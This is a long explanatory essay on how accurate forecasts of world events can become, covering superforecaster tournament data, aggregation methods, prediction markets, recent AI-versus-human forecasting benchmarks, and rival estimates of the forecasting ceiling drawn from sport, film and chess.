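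The superforecasters' score fell from 0.125 to 0.035 by the last week. Some of that improvement came from news that nobody could have foreseen in the first week, and some may have come from things the forecasters could have worked out at the start, but the scores don't separate the two.

Tetlock had studied longer horizons before the tournament. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* found that pundits predicted no better than a "dart-throwing chimp" and worse than ordinary people who followed the news. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years out.

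Some subjects stay predictable for longer. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. The forecasts covered the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

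So there is probably no single horizon at which political forecasting stops working. But the evidence on 25-year forecasts is thin, because there is only one course of events since 1988 to test them against, and a single event such as the break-up of the Soviet Union can decide many forecasts at once. Older records add little. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that past forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to check and rarely came with probabilities.

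### Averages that beat their members

Tournament data can show that forecasters are below the limit on accuracy even when nobody knows what that limit is. If the average of a group's forecasts scores better than every member over many questions, then every member could have done better. Beating the typical member isn't enough, because the Brier score of the averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the members' scores.

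Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, and each forecaster is equally likely to say 40% or 80%. Missing by 20 points adds a penalty of 0.04 to the expected score. If two forecasters err independently, their errors cancel half the time, so averaging their forecasts cuts the expected penalty to 0.02. Averaging ten independent forecasts cuts it to 0.004. If all ten forecasters had read the same misleading article and made the same mistake, averaging wouldn't help.

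Averaging can also produce forecasts that are too cautious. Suppose a question starts at 50%, and two forecasters find independent clues. Each clue alone justifies 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Someone who had both clues would multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%, but the average forecast is 75%. If both forecasters had found the same clue, 75% would have been right.

The usual remedy is extremizing, which means pushing the average away from 50%. The project used the formula

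p̂ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average forecast, p̂ is the adjusted one, and a sets the size of the push. Setting a to 2 turns 75% into 90%. For the fourth year, the researchers used earlier seasons to choose values of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters, which turn 75% into 84% and 81%. The superforecasters may have needed a smaller push because they had already shared more of their clues.

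Atanasov and colleagues tested how much crowd size mattered that year, when 139 superforecasters worked in ten teams. The plain average of all ten teams scored 0.083, while the average of two teams (24 to 28 people) scored about 0.088. Giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then extremizing the result, improved the ten-team score to 0.078. A crowd of about 25 superforecasters therefore had room to improve its score by at least about 11%.

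More superforecasters of the same kind would have added little. If the benefit of extra teams shrinks as it would if their errors were independent, the plain average of an unlimited number of teams would have scored about 0.082, hardly better than the average of ten. A larger group can't make up for a lack of skill either, since the plain average of 430 ordinary team forecasters scored a worse 0.114.

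The same data show that these crowds could gain little from better calibration. In Allan Murphy's three-part split of the Brier score, the calibration term made up only about 5% of the score of the superforecasters' combined forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor weren't sure how much allowance to make for poor calibration when comparing AI with people. The allowance would be small for these superforecasters, and an AI that beat their combined Brier score by more than 5% would have to be better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

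### Bias, missing information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits forecasters' errors into three parts to explain why some forecasters do better than others. It illustrates the parts with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.19.

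If she learns the result of the first toss, she will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this information improves her expected score to 0.125. If she mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, she will also say 0% or 50%, but her expected score worsens to 0.25 because her forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. This variation is called noise. If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36% and be too high on average, which is bias.

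In the full model, an event happens if the sum of all relevant signals, past and future, is above zero. Each forecaster has her own impression of that sum, Z. Her bias is the average difference between her impression and the true sum. Her information, γ, is the covariance between the two, which runs from 0 for knowing nothing to 1 for knowing everything. Her noise is whatever variance remains in her impression. She doesn't notice her own bias or noise, so she reports the probability

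p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project that were open for at most 180 days. They used the forecasts in place 30 days before each question was settled, and arranged every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. These are their estimates for untrained individuals and superforecasters on the same 140 questions. Each part's share of the improvement is calculated from their results.

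| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 32% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 50% |

The average Brier score was 0.19 for the untrained individuals and 0.08 for the superforecasters. By the model's estimate, the status quo changed in about 20% of cases, so someone who gave change a 20% chance every time would have scored 0.16. The superforecasters scored half that. The untrained individuals did worse than this constant forecast because they expected too much change and their forecasts varied too much.

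The benefit of fixing noise, bias or missing information depends on the other two. Perfect information is useless to someone whose forecasts swing at random between 0 and 100%. Satopää and colleagues therefore calculated the gain from fixing each one in every possible order and took the average. For the untrained individuals, removing all noise accounted for 55% of the possible improvement, removing bias for 25%, and supplying the missing information for 20%. But the missing information includes events that haven't happened yet, so no real forecaster could gain the full 20%.

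With the estimates for superforecasters, the model's formula gives an expected Brier score of about 0.13. Setting bias and noise to zero, while leaving information at 0.60, lowers it to about 0.10. By this calculation, an individual superforecaster could reduce their Brier score by a little over a fifth without new information, but would need more information to improve further.

That fraction is rough. The superforecasters' real score was 0.08, not 0.13, so the model matches the difference between the groups much better than it matches their actual scores. "Noise" is also a broad category that includes overconfidence, the errors of someone who follows a sensible clue that turns out to be irrelevant, and possibly errors that the model describes badly.

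A team can already get much of that fifth by averaging its members' forecasts. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex methods also reduce bias and extract more information. A noise-free AI that knew only what the superforecasters knew would therefore have a clear advantage over one superforecaster, but a much smaller advantage over the average forecast of a hundred.

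### Markets and polls

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Anyone with a better estimate can profit by trading until the price matches it. In Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, Tetlock said that markets should therefore "always win", in theory. If they did, the accuracy of market prices would be a natural estimate of how accurate forecasts from public information can be.

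The project tested this by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to markets or to "prediction polls", in which they stated probabilities. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports the results for 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good track records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

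That result partly reflected the type of market used, in which traders had to find one another and some questions attracted few of them. Atanasov and colleagues found that a market with an automated trader, which always offered a price, had Brier scores 14% better than the older type. In the fourth year, this kind of market was statistically tied with the team polls. The choice of forecasters mattered more. Averaged across markets and polls, crowds of superforecasters scored about 21% better than ordinary crowds roughly three times their size.

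Market prices were also less accurate than the traders' own information allowed. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining the traders' stated probabilities with market prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

The project's traders used play money, and people with real money at stake might have tried harder. In Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, superforecasters scored about 15% better on average than Polymarket, a real-money market, on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The test's 1,756 daily forecasts aren't independent results, because they concern far fewer meetings. Good Judgment also sells the superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the result.

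### The questions that tournaments leave out

Tournament organisers need questions with clear answers that arrive soon. Across the four years, half of the project's questions were open for 82 days or less. A government may care more about whether a war will leave a region more stable in twenty years, but nobody could score that forecast soon, and people would disagree about the answer. The tournament scores don't show whether humans are nearer the limit on such questions or further from it.

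The scores may also understate what people can do. The forecasters were volunteers, and a full-time team with a research budget might have beaten them. Later teams, such as the small group Samotsvety, may have been better. Competing for a place on a leaderboard can also encourage bad forecasts. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters underestimated the chance of change in roughly the last ten days of a question. They suspect that some people said 0% to get slightly ahead of their rivals, even though change was still possible.

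Individual failures don't show where the limit is either. In September 2011, the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.

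The trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, about what they would have got by saying 15% throughout and worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone. If such a killing had a 15% chance, the teams had forecast it perfectly and were unlucky. If a closer look at fights between coast guards and fishing crews would have justified 40%, they had a lot of room to improve. Their score is the same in both cases, and only someone who did better on many such questions could show that they had missed something.

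## AI systems against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the ForecastBench benchmark, and Metaculus runs the FutureEval benchmark and the seasonal Metaculus Cup. All three score AI systems and strong human forecasters on events that haven't happened yet. In 2024 and early 2025 the best humans were usually well ahead. By the summer of 2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up, but had no clear lead over a team of elite forecasters.

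### ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two types of question. Software writes the "dataset questions" by filling in templates with regularly updated statistics, such as share prices, economic figures and records of armed conflict. The "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and are often about one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgement in some ways, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data, which suits language models.

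In July 2026 the top system came from Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. The institute tested whether this system and the superforecasters could be equally accurate, and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. This means that if they were, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute says these results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead, though they can't prove that two forecasters are equal.

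Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. In a preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different ones. A raw Brier score would favor whoever got the easier questions, so ForecastBench uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. As a simplified example, suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on the old questions and a reference model scored 0.15. On the new questions, the same reference model scores 0.20 and a new AI system scores 0.15. The superforecasters and the new system each beat the reference model by 0.05, so their adjusted scores are equal.

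This assumes that the superforecasters would have kept the same lead over the reference model on the new questions. If the reference model did worse only because its knowledge was out of date, the new questions were no harder, and the superforecasters might have scored 0.10 again and won. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

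Good Judgment also objects, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that AI developers now know what kinds of dataset question to expect and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters didn't know in 2024. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers get several attempts. If twenty equally good systems enter, the one at the top will usually look better than it is.

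Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions are as different as they sound. One of the institute's examples was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and a sports database is a good starting point for forecasting that.

The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because it sets one AI model against the median of a group of superforecasters, as a reader of an earlier update by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out. A system that ties with that median is probably better than the typical superforecaster working alone, though perhaps not better than a team.

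### FutureEval

FutureEval gives humans and AI systems the same questions at the same time, so comparing them requires no adjustment for question difficulty. In spring 2026, ten Metaculus Pros forecast 99 questions. They had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, forecast during the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

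Metaculus chose the ten bots with the best results on the tournament's other questions, so a bot couldn't get into the team by being lucky on the 99. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams with a head-to-head score:

score = 100 × ln(b / h)

Here b is the probability the bot team gave to what happened, and h is the probability the Pro team gave to it. If the Pros gave the outcome 80% and the bots gave it 76%, the bots score −5.1. A score of zero is a tie. The last column of the table converts each average score into how much less probability the bots typically gave to the outcome.

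| Round | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% less |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% less |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% less |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% less |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by Ben Wilson, a research engineer at Metaculus (Wilson, 2026). We calculated the interval in the last row from the reported two-sided p-value of 0.935. The bots' true performance could have been anywhere from about 6 points better than the Pros' to 6 points worse. The change since spring was also well within the range of chance (p = 0.784), so we can't tell from these two rounds whether the bots are still improving relative to the Pros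 or have levelled off.

In the summer, four of the ten Pros scored better than every bot, down from nine in the spring. Individual rankings depend more on luck than team comparisons do, but these results still give reason to doubt that the tie between teams means the best bot is as good as the best person.

In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions (3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). There were only 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions, so these differences may not hold in a larger sample.

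FutureEval is the closest test so far of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because its bots compete against trained humans who work as a team. The bots haven't outperformed the humans, so the prediction still holds, but the lead the humans had in 2025 has almost disappeared.

### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the summer 2026 Cup. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot. He estimated that he spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing power, the Hindustan Times reported. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The autumn Cup runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus, so it has no final result yet.

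The Cup is a weaker test than FutureEval because its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. It also rewards people for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which helps a bot that can check the news at any hour. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", even though he works with the AI forecasting start-up Preseen and so has a financial reason to be impressed by them.

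### How many questions a fair test needs

One season of the Cup isn't enough to show which of two good forecasters is better. If one says 50% and the other says 60%, the second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.09 when the event happens, and the first's is better by 0.11 when it doesn't. So a single question shifts the comparison by about 0.1 either way, while the true difference in skill may be only 0.01. That difference still matters, because the best combined forecasts in the Good Judgment Project scored about 0.08, and an improvement of 0.01 would have removed about an eighth of their error.

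The number of questions needed to detect a real difference is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where d is the true average difference and σ is the standard deviation of the difference on individual questions. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With σ = 0.1 and d = 0.01, n is about 780.

At about fifty questions a season and three seasons a year, the Cup would need about 16 seasons, or more than five years, to reach 780 questions. Developers would have replaced their systems many times by then. In a single season, a forecaster who was truly better by 0.01 would have only about an 11% chance of a statistically significant win, and about a one in four chance of finishing behind the weaker forecaster.

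Three AI systems in the top five are better evidence than a single AI winner. But all three answered the same fifty questions, probably from much the same news, so the same luck may have helped all three. Related questions also provide less evidence than independent ones. If three questions depend on the price of oil, one unexpected event can decide all of them.

FutureEval has the same difficulty with its 99 questions. The interval for the spring round implies that the head-to-head score had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. With that much variation, 99 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. Reliably detecting a gap as small as the Pros' 1.25-point lead would take about 1,650 questions.

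The number of questions that humans can answer limits these tests. An AI system can answer thousands of questions cheaply, but hundreds of carefully researched human forecasts would be expensive.

### Trading profits

AI forecasting companies also point to their profits on prediction markets. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the summer Cup, started with $100,000 on Kalshi and had gained 6% since June, according to the Hindustan Times. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months.

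These are mostly the companies' own accounts of their successes, and traders who lost money have less reason to talk to journalists. Summer multiplied his money by about 55,000. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that, so if a million people tried it with large enough bets, about 18 would succeed without any skill. Summer may still have been skilled, but we heard about his result because it was so extreme.

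Profits also depend on how much a trader bets, how quickly she acts and how poor the other traders are. Four leading AI models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup and placed a virtual $100 bet on each one. They agreed on the most likely result in 92% of the matches, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. Betting the same amount on the market's favourite in every match would have returned more than any of the four models did.

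Even a long record of real profits would show only that a trader had beaten the available prices, not that she was better than a team of superforecasters, who might have beaten those prices by more.

### Questions that the contests leave out

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they choose one policy over another. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and were working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

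Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a cause. Suppose the economy is likely to be bad if the Democrats win the next election. Perhaps their policies would damage it, or perhaps they would win because it was already bad. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and measure its effect directly, though a game is easier to forecast than the real world.

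Human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Earlier in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, a forecast Alexander lists among their failures. (The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize.) Forecasters usually start from past frequencies, which may work badly when a field is changing quickly. But forecasts of AI progress tend to be right or wrong together, so several years of underestimates may amount to one large mistake rather than many separate ones.

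Nobody has had time to test modern AI systems on forecasts several years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an advantage in such long-range forecasts. Alexander suggests the ideal test would be to remove all knowledge of recent history from an AI and ask it to predict what came next. That would be difficult because even a little leftover knowledge could reveal the answers.

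### Where the accuracy comes from

The performance of AI forecasters depends heavily on the underlying language model. In the spring round of FutureEval, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. The bots in each pair differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the one that reasoned more did better in all eight pairs. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, extra reasoning raised the average score against Metaculus's other bots from 4.6 to 11.3. Better models and more reasoning could improve forecasts further, though the gains should shrink if the systems approach a limit.

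Developers also build scaffolds, software that gives a model search, tools and a fixed research procedure. Metaculus's *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Metaculus's own simple bots, which follow one standard prompt, used to compete with specialised ones. The best simple bot won the tournament in early 2025 but came 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

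The difference between models that use a standard prompt and specialised bots affects how to read predictions about when AI will overtake humans. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass its Pros by mid-2027, alongside results for models that used a standard prompt. Specialised bots had almost caught up by April 2026.

Much of a scaffold's value seems to come from wider research. Winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, though the better developers may have done more of everything. De Neufville thinks speed and breadth are AI's main advantage over people. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

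Some companies give their systems data that most people and public AI models can't easily access. Mantic uses specialised, paywalled datasets, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past accuracy so that its system can give more weight to the accurate ones. New information can lower the irreducible error, so adding data could keep improving accuracy after better reasoning has stopped helping. Liang's cheap winning bot suggests that a system doesn't need an expensive data collection to compete today, but fifty questions are too few to show that such data is useless.

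Most of the winning developers also combine several forecasts into one, which helps up to a point. In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding more, weaker bots lowered the score. In the summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, but all 274 bots together scored −12.08. Developers who already combine a few good systems probably can't gain much by adding more of the same kind.

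### Testing on past questions

AI developers can improve a system's forecasts through backtesting, a method human forecasters can't use on themselves. Developers give the system only the information that was available on some past date, ask it about an event whose outcome is now known, and compare its forecast with what happened. They can then change the instructions and ask the same question again, and the system won't remember its first attempt. This lets developers learn from thousands of questions without waiting for new events.

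Testing a forecasting system on past events works only if the system doesn't know the outcomes. The language model may have read about the event during training. An article first published before the event may have been updated afterwards, so a search for old articles can reveal the outcome. The choice of question can also be a clue. Someone who writes questions today about last year may ask whether a particular minister would resign because they know she did, and a system that always predicts dramatic events will then look accurate.

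A few such leaks can create a false lead. Suppose a system would have a Brier score of 0.16 without leaks, but it finds the answers to 10% of the questions and gives the right outcome a 90% chance on those. Its score on the leaked questions is 0.01, so its overall score falls to 0.145. This 0.015 improvement is larger than the 0.01 difference that took 780 questions to detect.

Backtests can also mislead developers when no answers have leaked. If developers try a hundred versions of a system on the same 200 past questions, the best version will have been partly lucky and will probably do worse on new ones. ForecastBench and FutureEval use questions about future events so that the answers can't leak. Backtests are still useful for improving a system, but weak evidence that it has beaten the best humans.

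### What a tie can tell us

Humans and AI systems could tie because both have reached the ceiling or because both have missed the same things, as they did with AI progress. Checking how much their forecasts differ can tell us more. On any yes-or-no question, the Brier score of the average of two forecasts equals the average of their two scores minus a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. If two forecasters tie over many questions but typically differ by 20 percentage points, their average will score about 0.01 better than either of them, so neither can have been at the ceiling. If they hardly ever differ, averaging gains almost nothing, and they may both be at the ceiling or both be missing the same things.

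A similar calculation works for FutureEval's scores. Given how much the scores varied in spring 2026, an equal average of the Pros' and the bots' forecasts would have scored at most about 0.4 points above the midpoint between the two teams' scores. That midpoint was about 0.6 points below the Pros' score, so the average would still have scored slightly lower than the Pros. Simple averaging would therefore have shown little or no room for improvement, although a better way of combining the forecasts might have done more.

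*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than prices on busy prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the prices had not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy.

In the World Cup test, none of the four AI models had a better Brier score than the betting market. That may be because it is hard to predict football matches better than the market does. But the models could look up the odds, and one cited the market in every forecast, so their forecasts may agree with the market's partly because they copied it.

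De Neufville's experience with Preseen's system is a better reason to doubt that AI has reached a ceiling. He says that AI forecasters can't always open web pages that people can read. They also sometimes misapply probability, are overconfident in their reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make. If these faults make their forecasts much less accurate and they still tie with the Pros, they must be better than the Pros at something else, and fixing the faults should put them ahead.

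## Estimates of the forecasting ceiling from markets, simple models and chess

Nobody has directly measured the irreducible error in forecasting world events, so people have estimated the ceiling by analogy with other fields. They take the margin by which a better method beat a good one there, and assume the best possible forecaster would beat the best humans by a similar margin. Daniel Reeves used data from sport and film to argue that the margin is small. Scott Alexander used the same data, along with a well-known forecasting team and the history of computer chess, to argue that it may be larger.

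### What markets add to simple models

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with very simple statistics on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. It covered sport and film partly because they had some of the deepest and most mature prediction markets, so a lack of traders would be unlikely to explain poor results from the markets.

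Their crudest football model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, whoever was playing. A second model added each team's share of wins in its last 16 games:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's share − visitors' share)/2

If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 8, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 70%. It leaves out injuries, weather and everything else about the game. For films, the crudest model predicted that every one would take $8.1 million. The better one used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before release.

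The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. For yes-or-no forecasts, it is the square root of the Brier score.

| Prediction | Crudest model | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final margin in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Film revenue, logarithmic scale | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

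The market's error was 3% smaller than the simple model's in football and 6% smaller in film. Each week of the 2008 football season, Goel and colleagues also recruited 100 people through a website for odd jobs and paid them three cents per forecast, with no reward for accuracy. The average forecast of those who called themselves confident was nearly as accurate as the betting markets, with a root mean squared error of 0.47 on which team would win, compared with 0.46 for the markets.

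Goel and colleagues also looked for obvious mistakes in the football betting market. They gave a statistical model the market's forecast and the names of both teams, so that it could correct the market if bettors habitually overrated some teams. The error stayed at 13.3 points. They concluded that extra information brings steeply diminishing returns and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

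### Reeves and Alexander on the same numbers

Reeves takes the result to mean that little predictable structure remains once a forecaster has used the obvious facts. In AGI Friday, he calls a game between two top teams roughly a coin flip. He says that accounting for home advantage improves the forecast a little and that studying the star players' Twitter feeds barely improves it at all. He doubts that even a superintelligence could do much better than giving the top-seeded team a 60% chance, and he thinks most things people want to predict are like that. But he concedes in a footnote that "all bets are off" for an actual superintelligence, since he has only the next couple of years in mind. This makes his claim a forecast about the next few generations of AI rather than an estimate of the ceiling.

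Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that sport is a bad place to look for predictability because its organisers deliberately reduce it. They use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams close to equal, since few people would watch if the favourite always won. He adds that 3% sounds small only because the remaining error is so large. Knowing which teams were playing and their records cut the football error by 0.8 points, and the market cut it by another 0.4, half as much.

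The simple model explains about 11% of the variation in football margins and the market about 16%, which is a substantial gain. But by the same measure, the film results support Reeves. Screens and searches cut the error by 1.21, and the market cut it by only 0.04 more, raising the share of variation explained from 87% to 88%. Alexander correctly points out that the simple film model already included information about which films were blockbusters, but Reeves's argument is that a couple of obvious facts provide most of the predictive accuracy.

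Neither yardstick shows how much of the remaining error a better forecaster could remove. An error of 0.65 on this logarithmic scale is a factor of about 1.9, so a film that the market expected to earn $10 million would typically earn between about $5 million and $19 million. Some of that range may be due to luck, and a forecaster who had watched the film might be able to narrow it.

Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams and repeated the football test on the 37% of games in which a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 games met a team that had lost at least 9. The two markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points, the simple model's was 13.5, and the crudest model's rose to 15.1. Knowing the teams' records reduced the error by 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 in the full test, as Alexander would expect. The markets were still only slightly more accurate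 than the simple model, as Reeves would expect.

However, these games weren't very lopsided. A game between a team with nine wins and a team with seven would qualify, and the simple model gives such a favourite only a 64% chance of winning at home. Many political questions are far more one-sided. Alexander's example is whether the US will bomb Canada in the next month, where a forecaster can safely be more than 99% confident that it won't.

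In his main statistical reply, he compares Brier scores. In the football data, the markets beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.04. On Metaculus, where most of the questions are about geopolitics, Pro Forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. They have already achieved about three times the improvement that the football figure would suggest is possible.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because always saying 50% is a much worse strategy when most of the answers are "no". Suppose that 20% of the questions resolve "yes", about the rate at which the status quo changed in the Good Judgment Project's data. Someone who knew only this and always said 20% would score 0.16, which is 0.09 better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The Pros would beat the constant 20% forecast by 0.04, while the football markets beat a constant 58% forecast by about 0.03. The Pros would still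 have removed roughly twice as large a share of the constant forecast's error (25% against 13%), but the threefold difference would mostly reflect how rarely the status quo changes.

Simple methods have also done well in politics. Goel and colleagues cite a statistical correction of opinion polls that beat the Iowa Electronic Markets, a real-money election market. They also cite a model based on voters' views of a single issue, which beat the market at picking winners but not at predicting vote shares. More trading may not have helped in sport. Alexander asked Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to repeat the study with recent bets on Polymarket and Kalshi. It reported nearly the same small advantage despite far more trading, but he couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result.

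Reeves's comparison with next month's weather has a similar problem. In a discussion with readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that nobody can predict the weather six months ahead, but forecasters can now predict it six days ahead, much better than they could in 1990. They can also say whether a strong El Niño is likely in six months. Whether an election is more like six-day or six-month weather depends on the election and how far away it is. Alexander thinks some questions, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, may have almost no irreducible error, because someone who truly understood AI and economics could work out the answer. That seems too strong, since wars and new laws could change the outcome, but the ceiling for football still doesn't apply to every question.

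### Three anchors

Alexander then tries to estimate the ceiling numerically. On his forecasting scale, a forecaster who always says 50% scores −20, professional superforecasters score 35, and perfection is about 100. He computes three "anchors", each assuming that the best possible AI would beat the best humans by the margin seen in a known comparison.

The first estimate assumes that AI could improve on the best human team by as much as markets improve on simple models, which gives a ceiling of 56. Alexander converts Reeves's RMSE figures to Brier scores and then to his own scale. He doesn't show the steps, but a short calculation gives the same number. The Brier score is the square of the RMSE, so a 6% cut in RMSE is a 12% cut in the Brier score (0.94² = 0.88). If the best human team scores 50, it is 50 points from perfection, and closing 12% of that gap takes the AI to 56. The 3% cut in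 RMSE from football would take it only to 53.

The second estimate assumes that the ceiling is as far above Samotsvety, a small team of experienced forecasters with good tools, as Samotsvety is above professional superforecasters. The statistics on Samotsvety's own track-record page suggest a score of 50, which is 15 points above the professionals. Adding another 15 points gives a ceiling of 65.

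The third estimate comes from chess. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, removing one of its pawns would have been enough to give the human the advantage again. According to Alexander, the handicap needed has since grown to 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to 3 because it may still be growing. He estimates three pawns are worth three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Treating Samotsvety as the champion and a Metaculus Pro as the grandmaster, he adds three times Samotsvety's lead over the Pros to Samotsvety's score and gets a ceiling of around 85.

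All three anchors depend on Samotsvety's true score. Alexander calls its track-record page "something of an advertisement", because the numbers are objective but the team can choose which ones to report. A reviewer suggested to him that the score would be more like 40 in messier real-world conditions. Samotsvety also became known because of its record, and forecasters who become known that way have usually had some luck. The table recalculates each anchor for different scores.

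| Samotsvety's true score | Gain like simple model to market (6%) | Gain like professionals to Samotsvety | Gain like top humans to chess programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 47 | 45 | 55 |
| 45 | 51 | 55 | 75 |
| 50 | 56 | 65 | 95 |

A 10-point uncertainty in one team's score moves the chess-based estimate by 40 points. Alexander's published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because 65 requires a Samotsvety score of 50 and 85 requires a score of 47.5.

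The scale is logarithmic, so ten points at the bottom represent more real progress than ten at the top, yet the anchors are calculated by adding and multiplying distances as if every point represented the same amount. Alexander acknowledges this problem but proceeds "nervously" because he thinks most of the distortion is below zero. He also says that he relied increasingly on AI for his rough arithmetic, and that the smart people he asked to check it probably asked their own AIs.

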